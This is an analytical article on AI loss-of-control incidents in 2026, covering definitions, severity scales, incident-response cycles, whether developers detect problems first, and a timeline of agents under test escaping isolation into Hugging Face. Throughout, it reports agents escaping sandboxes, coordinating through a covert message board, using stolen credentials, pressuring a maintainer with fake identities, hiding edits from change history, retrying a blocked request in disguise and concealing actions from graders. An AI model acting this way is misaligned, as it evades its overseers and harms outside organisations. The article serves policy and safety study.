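# AI developers as the first to detect loss of control: incident reporting and internal circuit-breakers

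## What a loss-of-control incident is and how one is managed

In AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people can regain it only with great difficulty, or not at all. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. It became less theoretical in the summer of 2026, when AI models went beyond the tests evaluators had set and, without being told to, acted on other organisations' computer systems. People regained control in each case. The companies that build the models are usually the first to see such behaviour, so managing an incident depends in large part on what they watch for, whom they tell and how fast they can stop a system.

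A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its models increasingly work as agents, meaning they carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or code. Some of this work happens in internal deployment, where a developer uses its own model inside the company, sometimes before releasing it to the public and sometimes without ever releasing it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) singles out internal deployment because an agent there may be able to change the company's code, its infrastructure and possibly the pipelines that train and test the agent itself. It defines a developer as having lost control internally once its staff can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes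 in time to prevent serious harm.

### Why no event of 2026 clearly qualifies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) defines loss of control more strictly, as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An agent that runs without direction for three days until an engineer switches it off meets only the first condition. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this older wording left unclear whether an incident would count if recovery were feasible but very expensive. The 2026 definition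 includes such incidents.

Such a scenario requires AI systems with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities, because agents lost track of long tasks and models had copied themselves to new servers only in the laboratory. Part of that judgement was soon out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

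The same analysis, by a US security-policy non-profit, covers two more cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the live internet, with break-ins at three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on August 4 that an agent had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

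Hugging Face contained the intruder, and the maintainer rejected the code. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (2026) recounts that the British testers ended their runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing odd data transfers. So these cases don't meet the second half of the definition, even if the first half arguably held for a few days in July.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagrees. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he told a conference in November, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), and he pointed to the large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure that the agents had taken over. The article also cites a United Nations scientific panel with a lower threshold, which is that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.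 By that test the July incident probably qualifies. The dispute is mostly about the word, but not entirely, because nobody has put a figure on "extremely costly". It is unclear whether an incident that tied up much of a developer's computing for months would meet that description.

Using the term "loss of control" more loosely produces far higher incident counts. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) says that the Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project, recorded more than 300 reported incidents in July alone, but the project's scope includes systems that lie to users or ignore instructions.

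The summer cases are better called precursor incidents, meaning events in which a system acts outside its authorised bounds but people regain control with ordinary effort and expense. Researchers study them partly because catastrophic loss of control has never happened. Carlucci and colleagues note that this historical rate of zero is one reason the usual quantitative risk models fail. The stronger reason for studying precursor incidents is that an AI system escaping human control would also need to take access that nobody granted it, or deceive a person who stood in its way. The damage was small partly because Hugging Face is an AI company that defends itself with AI. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that similar intrusions at less well defended organisations could easily have done more harm.

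Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* (2026) warns against reading the British testers' figures as a failure rate for AI products on the market, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards.

US agencies have since given this kind of event an official category. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that a control incident, as the agencies define it, occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or on human oversight. The definition excludes events in which an attacker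 planted the instruction. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The definition of a control incident covers both precursor incidents and outright loss of control, because it does not depend on how hard it was to regain control.

### Two graded scales

A yes-or-no definition is little help in judging how close an event came to loss of control, so Stix and colleagues proposed degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four existing definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They rated each scenario on severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic damage as a proxy for both.

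Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of severity. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain, as when a coding agent wiped a production database despite an instruction to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion in losses. This is the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict. Because none was a Deviation, Stix and colleagues do not count Deviations as loss of control, though they allow that some may be "canaries in the coal mine".

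The scale uses the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so both axes of Stix and colleagues' graph show the same measurement. The graph therefore has no proper place for an agent that is very hard to dislodge but has done little damage so far. This weakness matters for early detection because developers would badly want to know about such an agent.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) grades warning signs as well as damage. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of a goal the developers did not intend) and gradual drift in behaviour. Six levels describe where and how often the indicators appear.

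| Level | What observers see |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators in the same system or context, or growing frequency and sophistication |
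| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Compromised control mechanisms, ineffective countermeasures and harm at scale |

Level 5 comes closest to loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. In August the Institute for Security and Technology put the three summer incidents at Level 2 because the behaviour had reached real systems and all the cases showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

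The Level 2 rating is a defensible compromise, but the schema's wording leaves room to dispute it. In the British case, the same analysts identified three indicators together (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and two in one context appear to be enough for Level 3. Level 4's description includes three in a single case, but it also mentions widespread incidents and measurable harm, and the British investigators found no harm. One could also argue for a lower rating, because all these agents were undergoing an evaluation.

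The same incidents would presumably all rank as Deviations on the Apollo scale, since the published accounts describe nothing near $1.4 billion in damage. The two ratings are compatible because the Apollo scale measures damage, while the other measures progress toward loss of control. The other scale is more useful to a developer who has to decide quickly whether to stop a run, because damage figures arrive late.

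### The steps from detection to recovery

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes the cycle security teams use for computer intrusions and adapts it to AI systems that have slipped out of control. The cycle begins with detection, when someone notices worrying behaviour, meaning behaviour that suggests control may be weakening, whether or not harm has followed. The detection lag is the time from the start of the behaviour until someone able to stop it recognises it for what it is. Gruetzemacher considers incidents much easier to detect when they start inside a developer's own environment than when they start outside it.

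Staff next have to verify whether the alarm is real and identify its cause, which might be a software fault, a human intruder or an agent acting on its own. Some incidents may develop faster than people can make decisions, but the most drastic countermeasures require very high confidence that the threat is real.

Gruetzemacher leaves both steps outside his framework and argues only that the response should still work when they go badly. This is a large omission because no response can start until somebody has noticed something. Detection also seems to lag in practice. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that developers tightened containment quickly after the summer, while the ability to detect loss of control fell behind the models' capabilities.

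Containment stops an incident from spreading before anyone has removed its cause. It targets the things an AI system needs to run and act. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and the power supply, roughly in order of how much collateral damage a shutdown would do. Containment can succeed even if the system survives, as long as it can no longer operate freely.

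Threat neutralization then removes the cause. It is a separate step because the incident could resume if operators lifted the restrictions first. Neutralization is sometimes easy, as when engineers disable the mechanism a group of agents used to coordinate. Gruetzemacher's hard case is an agent that has hidden pieces of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the agent once restrictions ease. He concedes that such an agent might run very slowly, and nothing of the kind has happened. But the possibility is why he advises bringing systems back in a diagnostic "safe mode" first.

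During recovery, responders repair the damage, including any caused by containment, and use what they learned to improve the next response. In a severe incident, containment could cause very large damage, because a network or power shutdown lasting days would break supply chains. The October practices from the US agencies follow a similar cycle, starting with preparation and ending with reporting.

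### Accidental and adversarial incidents, and three classes of severity

The right way to contain an incident depends on why people lost control. Gruetzemacher calls the loss adversarial when an AI system itself works to undermine human control, and accidental when it results from how systems interact. For example, agents may respond to one another faster than people can follow, or compete for energy or money until they exhaust the supply. He also counts gradually becoming dependent on AI as accidental. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and treat it separately from active loss of control.

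Gruetzemacher assigns automatic circuit-breakers to accidental incidents, because cutting the links that drive a runaway interaction ends it, and escalatory measures to adversarial incidents, because an adversary adapts to each countermeasure. People authorise the escalatory measures one by one and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

The summer incidents fit neither type well. The Institute for Security and Technology found agents fixed on completing a task, with no sign of a broader goal, but one of them tried to deceive a person to get its way. Gruetzemacher admits that the types overlap and that his framework does not explain how to tell them apart during detection. In the first hours, a developer will often not know which type it faces. It is safer to assume the adversarial type, because an automatic stop that resets too early gives an adversary a second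 chance.

He also sorts incidents into three classes, by how much infrastructure people must restrict to contain them. The examples that follow are invented.

A Class 0 incident needs only local measures, which at most disrupt a single data centre. Suppose an agent that tests software overnight at an AI developer starts running copies of itself on idle machines nearby. An engineer sees the unexplained load, disconnects the cluster and deletes the copies by morning.

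Containing a Class 1 incident requires serious restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network. If the copies had reached rented servers at several cloud companies in four countries and were paying for them with stolen credentials, governments and providers would have to take whole regions offline together. Hospitals and banks that rely on those regions would lose service for days.

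Class 2 calls for a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. For example, agents might embed themselves in the control systems of power grids and factories on three continents and reverse every attempt to remove them, and governments would then cut the electricity to whole countries. Gruetzemacher expects such measures to harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water, and he would reserve them for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently.

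His rule is to move up a class when the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the next class of measures would do. He grants that the borders between classes are unclear. The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is probably large, though, because an AI system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to have stopped at two or three.

Class 0 fits poorly with the strict definition that Gruetzemacher adopts, because regaining control is hardly "extremely costly" if a developer can end the incident without outside help. He responds that a Class 0 incident can still do heavy damage before it ends. For example, an agent could spread malware from a data centre through numerous unknown software flaws until someone detects it and shuts it down. He published this in May 2026, two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face. He places most of the responsibility for Class 0 incidents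 on frontier developers because he thinks that, without significant regulation, nobody else is likely to stop an adversarial incident before it escalates beyond Class 0.

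## The argument that only developers can catch dangerous behaviour early

Gruetzemacher argues in his paper's closing recommendations that, without significant regulatory intervention, only AI developers are likely to be able to keep a true adversarial incident within Class 0, where measures at a single data centre are enough to end it. He therefore wants developers to write their own incident plans, including internal circuit-breakers and protocols for reporting worrying behaviour. Circuit-breakers are mechanisms that a developer sets up in advance to stop or isolate AI activity when a stated condition is met.

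The paper offers very little support for the claim, because its framework leaves detection out. Yet Gruetzemacher introduces this recommendation as one about detection, so he recommends more than he argues. The claim could still be right, and other researchers have published much of the evidence it needs. With their work filled in, the argument has four premises:

1. Dangerous behaviour tends to appear first inside the company that trained the model.
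2. Only the developer holds the evidence that would reveal it: the model's reasoning, the activity logs, the weights and the training history.
3. Only the developer can stop the system cheaply.
4. Containment costs far more once the system has spread.

None of these premises is simply false, but the ones about evidence and about how easily a model can be stopped are much weaker once the model leaves the developer's own servers.

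### Where dangerous behaviour first appears

The case for looking inside the company comes mainly from Apollo Research. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that the most advanced systems exist inside a developer before anywhere else. They also give reasons to expect more trouble there than among customers. Staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because they lack the usual safety training. An internal agent may also have permission to change the company's code, or even the tools that oversee it. And because nobody outside is checking, a company may learn what its system can do mostly by using it, and so find some safety problems only after something has failed.

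Stix and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that this was largely conjecture. One of their few documented facts was that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

A much better documented case followed a year later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Staff got access on February 24, 2026, and the announcement came on April 7. Even then, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

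Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model's capabilities had jumped during training, so for the first time the company kept a new model away from its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team examined it. The team ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including trying to get the model to steal its own weights and replaying a week of real coding requests from staff. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

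Over the following weeks Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. One version edited files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history. Early versions also read the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. When a researcher asked the model to shut down one evaluation job, it took down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. In a behavioural test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked.

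The 24-hour review had missed the most worrying of these behaviours, and Anthropic says it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them. It gives several reasons. The automated tests could not imitate the very long sessions on networked computers where the problems occurred. The worst behaviours were rare, so spotting them required very many transcripts. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work that the whole company would give the model.

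Outside partners were also trying the model on a small scale and reported no serious incidents. That fits the premise that only developers can catch dangerous behaviour early, though a small pilot could easily miss something this rare.

Developers may also not be the first to see a dangerous behaviour if it is rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. If a behaviour has an independent one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each session, the chance of seeing it at least once in N sessions is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N, or about 10% for 100,000 sessions, 63% for a million and 95% for three million. A short period of internal use before release may not produce enough sessions, in which case the behaviour will first appear among customers. Delaney and colleagues write that this period seems to have become shorter since GPT-4, but that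 companies may start holding back models that speed up AI research, to avoid helping competitors.

Developers are poorly placed to detect another kind of incident from inside their own offices. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) worry most in the near term about agents that an institution has deployed legitimately and that then go further than anyone intended. Their example is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) coding agent that was given a routine bug-fix task in December 2025 and chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which took the service down for 13 hours. This would have been hard to predict from a laboratory test, because the danger came as much from the setting as from the model.

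Gruetzemacher can answer that he was writing about true adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against human control, and that an overzealous repair is not one. This is fair, but it narrows his claim. Accidental incidents may be more common, and when several companies' agents interact, no single developer would see the whole problem.

### Who holds the evidence

Most of what Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview came from material that no outsider had. An automated review of several hundred thousand sampled training transcripts found the model trying to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeding in about 0.01%. Offline monitoring, in which software checks the logs of staff sessions afterwards, also found attempts to bypass restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses.

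Anthropic's researchers also looked at the model's internal activity. During some of the cover-ups, they found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. In one training episode, the model internally worked out how to hide its actions from the software that graded them. None of this appeared in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers, so someone with access only to the text would have missed it.

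Some traces did reach the public. The exploit details were on open websites, and in a separate incident the model posted internal technical material on the code-sharing site GitHub. But an outsider who found either would have had little reason to suspect that an AI model had exceeded its instructions.

Bollinger and colleagues have the most developed proposal for detecting loss of control without the developers' help. They interviewed 14 practitioners, from security engineers to human-rights investigators, and drew up a list of 12 traces that an uncontrolled system might leave. They would give priority to three kinds of monitoring:

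- collecting conversations with AI systems that users have posted publicly, and searching them for deception or scheming
- checking public network records for AI systems that open unexpected connections or copy themselves to new servers
- comparing what an AI system tells its operators with what it actually does

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, already collects public conversations. It analysed more than 183,000 transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period. In March, Anthropic accidentally left material about Mythos Preview in an unsecured data cache, so outsiders learned of the model's existence, its capabilities and the company's internal risk assessment from open sources weeks before the announcement.

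This is useful work, but it can't do the job Gruetzemacher gives to developers. Users can only post conversations with a model they have access to, which is too late to catch anything that happens in internal deployment. The monthly count also depends on how many people use AI agents and how many of them share what they see, so its rise doesn't necessarily mean that models became 4.9 times worse. The leak depended on a mistake by Anthropic, and knowing that a model exists doesn't reveal that it is hiding its edits.

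Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They see open-source methods as a complement to other monitoring, too slow and uncertain to catch a loss of control on their own while it is happening. Much of the most telling evidence is in private logs. Nobody has validated the methods against a real case, because none has been confirmed.

Cloud companies are a more serious rival to the developer in catching dangerous behaviour early. An advanced agent usually runs on a model too large for an ordinary computer, so each step of its reasoning passes through a data centre, and a few cloud providers operate most of the suitable ones. Bollinger and colleagues consider this traffic the most reliable place to look. They say that outsiders can monitor it without privileged access, which seems optimistic, because in their own table they rate the feasibility of spotting unexpected connections or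 replication as low unless a regulator provides access. The cloud companies already have the data, so they don't need a regulator to provide it.

Victims also have evidence, because they can monitor their own systems, and Hugging Face noticed July's break-in before OpenAI did. But only the developer has evidence from the earliest stage, before the AI has touched anything that belongs to someone else.

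Whether only developers can catch dangerous behaviour early depends partly on whom they allow to examine their internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that without such access, it is hard for outsiders to check a developer's account beyond what the developer chooses to disclose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes pilots in which staff from the evaluation organisation METR worked inside AI companies with access to their internal systems.

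### Deployments that developers cannot see

After release, the developer can see less of what a model does, in some cases because customers want it that way. Many regulated businesses prefer zero data retention, under which the provider analyses each prompt and answer and then discards them. Software can still check each exchange as it happens, but cannot compare it with one from last week.

Anthropic writes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and that it also needs to catch agents that engage in destructive behaviour on their own. It therefore began keeping data for 30 days, starting with its model Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic tells customers that no employee can read the stored conversations by default, and that a small group of approved reviewers gets access only in cases such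 as an automated flag.

Anthropic has since given businesses the option of keeping their activity data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Automated systems still search it for misuse, but the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it. The first person to recognise an agent slipping out of control would then be someone on the customer's security team, if that team has the staff to follow up its alerts.

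Coverage also varies between models on the same platform. Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers run other companies' models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing.

There are good privacy reasons for this. As long as the developer or a cloud partner operates the servers the model runs on, one of them can probably still cut off an account, even if neither can read what the agent has been doing.

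With open-weight models that option disappears as well, because anyone can download, modify and run the published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that the developer no longer has a central point from which to observe how people use the model, and cannot take the model back. A developer can build identifying marks into a model or its output to help trace modified copies to their source, although such marks are harder to sustain once others control the weights. It can also watch for abuse of similar models that it hosts itself, monitor the modified versions that people share publicly, and exchange early warnings with other companies. These methods may reveal types of misuse, but they do not fully replace central observation of how people use the model.

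Bollinger and colleagues find that outsiders, too, have less to observe as agents move from the cloud to local machines. Open weights let any competent researcher study a model's internals, but only the person running a particular copy can see what it is doing at a given moment, and that person may have removed the safeguards or may not be looking.

For an open-weight developer, the argument holds only until the day of publication. The weeks before then matter more than they do for a hosted model, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. A 24-hour review missed problems in Mythos Preview, so a developer about to publish weights probably needs a long period of monitored internal use first.

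### Who can stop the system, and at what price

For an adversarial incident in Class 0, Gruetzemacher's measures are closer monitoring, isolation of the affected system and possibly another AI system to work against the intruder. A developer can do all of this on its own equipment without asking anyone, and it can take little effort. In one of the Mythos Preview incidents, a permission check in Anthropic's coding tool stopped an early version of the model from starting a process with extra privileges. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again, and the tool blocked that too.

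Other parties can also stop an agent, but their methods have drawbacks. A victim that expels an intruding agent protects only itself, and the agent can still try other organisations. A cloud company can cut off the agent's computing power, but if its suspicion is wrong, it has shut down a customer's business. Only the developer can both switch the model off at the source and use the training record to find out why it behaved as it did.

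This advantage depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. Delaney and colleagues stress that an unauthorised copy takes a model out of the developer's control entirely. In the Mythos Preview escape, the model broke out of a computer that was separate from the system holding its weights, and it showed no ability to reach them.

The premise that late containment costs far more is partly true by definition. A Class 1 incident necessarily costs more to contain than a Class 0 incident because the scale of the restrictions defines the classes. The premise still needs evidence that an undetected system would move up a class.

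Gruetzemacher's reasoning here depends on what he calls the self-exfiltration window, a short phase in which a capable system has begun to operate independently but has not yet set up backup copies, so it still relies on computers that people can identify and disconnect. Once the window closes, the system may be spread across consumer devices that no authority can easily reach, and several governments may have to act together. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, similarly warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. This is a plausible account of how delay would make containment harder, but no AI system is known to have gone through such a window.

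If this argument is roughly right, developers should act on quite weak evidence. In an invented example, pausing a suspicious run costs $1 million and containing the same system later would cost $10 billion. An effective pause would then be worth its cost whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds 1 in 10,000. But the developer bears the cost of every false alarm, while most of the $10 billion would fall on other people.

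### What the argument does not establish

The four premises mainly concern whether developers are able to detect dangerous behaviour. The claims that they will detect it, and that the responsibility should be theirs alone, each need separate support.

The evidence that developers can catch dangerous behaviour is fairly good, at least for models they run on their own servers. But "early" may have to mean during deployment rather than before it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude from the failed review that tests before deployment cannot be the main means of control, partly because models can often tell when they are being tested. They would rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a model may continue. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered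 whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

Their advice strengthens the developer's position because the developer owns the live data. It is also an admission that some dangerous behaviour will be discovered only after a model has started real work with real permissions.

Whether developers will detect dangerous behaviour depends on how closely they watch and how they interpret what they see. According to Stix and colleagues, companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety for internal systems than for products, where customers and reputation are at stake. Developers also become less vigilant as they get used to a model. Mythos Preview seemed so reliable that Anthropic's staff gave it wider permissions than earlier models and checked on it less often. The company had a warning, because its monitoring of the training runs had shown the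 model cheating on tasks in loosely similar ways. Anthropic found this concerning but could not tell how it would carry over to real use, and it misjudged the risk despite having the relevant evidence.

A developer that recognises the danger also has to know when to treat it as an emergency. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher urges developers to write reporting protocols, so he evidently doesn't take their good conduct for granted.

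Even if developers are the first to notice dangerous behaviour, it does not follow that they alone should be responsible for dealing with it. A tanker's crew will notice a leak before the coastguard does, but the coastguard is still needed. Somani and colleagues ask developers for escalation procedures, regular drills, and fast, flexible containment measures. They say governments should consider mandatory reporting and protected channels for whistleblowers, and should keep track of large computing resources. Bollinger and colleagues want a monitoring body that is independent of developers, partly because companies and governments may both lack enough reason to watch every AI model and share what they find.

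Gruetzemacher doesn't claim that developers are solely responsible, and his qualification about "significant regulatory intervention" concedes that current law is what makes them the only ones able to act. Legislators could change that. A regulator with live access to a company's monitoring and the power to order a pause would be a second party capable of keeping an incident within Class 0. The developer would probably still be the first to know, since an inspector would be reading the developer's own logs, so it is much safer to claim that developers are the first to detect an incident than that only they can.

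Some law already covers what happens inside AI companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Delaney and colleagues describe as substantially identical, require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to guard against models that copy themselves out of the company's systems or commit sabotage.

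This probably doesn't amount to significant intervention in Gruetzemacher's sense. The two state laws set no minimum standard for a developer's plan and give developers wide discretion over what to report. They also call for reports on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Mythos Preview was publicly announced six weeks after its first internal use, so a model could go through that whole period between two reports.

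## What OpenAI saw, and when it acted, in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their isolation and entered Hugging Face's production systems. The incident is a good test of the argument that developers can catch dangerous behaviour early, because OpenAI's August technical report records what its staff noticed and did, and when, in places to the minute. Staff had noticed parts of the behaviour weeks before the intrusion, but they missed the intrusion itself, which Hugging Face caught.

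The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack software through a specified flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

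OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But they all fetched software packages from the same internal server, and some learned to leave messages for one another there. OpenAI calls this the message board.

| Date (UTC) | What OpenAI's staff had in front of them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
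| June 27 | A security tool flags scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert follows an outage of the package server; responders find signs of an administrator-level break-in | They take the server offline, revoke credentials and rebuild it |
| July 7 | The repairs are in place | Cyber evaluations resume |
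| July 11–13 | OpenAI records no alert during the intrusion | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown AI system | The next day OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual activity involving the package server's access rights | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their cases |

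The intrusion happened 14 days after the June alert. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 on July 11, a little over eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover it. Responders then took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping runs.

The detection lag is harder to state because it depends on which behaviour one counts and who counts as having recognised it. The lag was 69 days if measured from the first message on the board, on May 12, to the day OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face. But the responders of June 27 already knew about the board. If that counts as detection, the lag was 46 days and the rest of the delay had some other cause.

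### The sighting in May

An agent in a training run posted the first message, asking whether anyone else had a missing file it needed. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. The internal team noticed the board around May 26, about two weeks after the agents did, which was reasonably quick given that nobody had been looking for this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told anyone else what it had observed. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment and alignment, and that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the board existed. The evidence fits either a failure of understanding, in which the team thought the behaviour was a curiosity, or a failure of communication, in which the team raised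 it but nobody passed the report on.

The agents had also accessed systems outside OpenAI before July. On May 13, one of them searched Hugging Face with a login token that a user had accidentally exposed online. On May 26, others used exposed tokens to write to the platform. OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion, and to Hugging Face it would probably have looked like ordinary account use. Still, 59 days before the intrusion, an agent had used a stranger's credentials to get at a file, which is a small version of what happened in July.

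Not acting on the May sighting did further harm because the research model was still in training. OpenAI later reviewed the chain of thought from one of the training runs behind the model and found that unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. OpenAI believes the habit arose because agents generalised from exercises in which they were meant to work together, and that further training then reinforced it. The agents that set up a new message board in July came from a model trained while the old board was running. If someone had shut that board down in May, the model OpenAI tested might have behaved better.

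### The decision on June 27

The response to the June alert is the hardest part of the record to excuse. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. On-call staff still advised that stopping the run was not required.

OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons, though one can guess at some. Agents in ExploitGym are assigned to break into software, so the test produces suspicious traffic whenever it works as intended, and people who watch such tests presumably get used to alarms. As far as the responders could tell, the activity was also still inside OpenAI's research network. But the task did not call for messages between agents or for an attack on the package server, and the responders had identified both, so the failure was in what they decided to do about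 them.

The responders missed that agents had gained administrator control of the server on the evening of June 26. OpenAI records finding this only on July 5, nearly nine days later. Had the responders known, they might well have given different advice. What they did know, like the May team's knowledge, did not spread. Eight days after responders identified the message board, the leaders in charge of the next incident were unaware of it.

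Stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the intrusion. The agents that entered Hugging Face belonged to runs launched on or after July 7, which might have gone ahead unchanged. A stop would mainly have forced someone to explain why it was necessary and to decide whether the isolation was good enough before anyone started another run. The downside would have been a delayed benchmark result.

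### The restart on July 7

OpenAI learned of the break-in on its package server because the agents overloaded it. The server went down late on July 4, and while restoring it, staff found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created. Agents that generated less traffic might have kept their access for longer.

The response was competent but limited. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to gain control, and told the software's maker about the flaw. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, so the repair seemed to work. The rebuild also cleared the message board.

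All this treated the event as a software fault. But the agents also kept looking for such faults, and OpenAI was about to launch tens of thousands of agents on the same benchmark. Some of the tasks may have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI later found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget will try many things, and closing one route does little to stop it from trying others.

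The earliest transcripts METR obtained begin around 21:00 on July 7. By 00:06 on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

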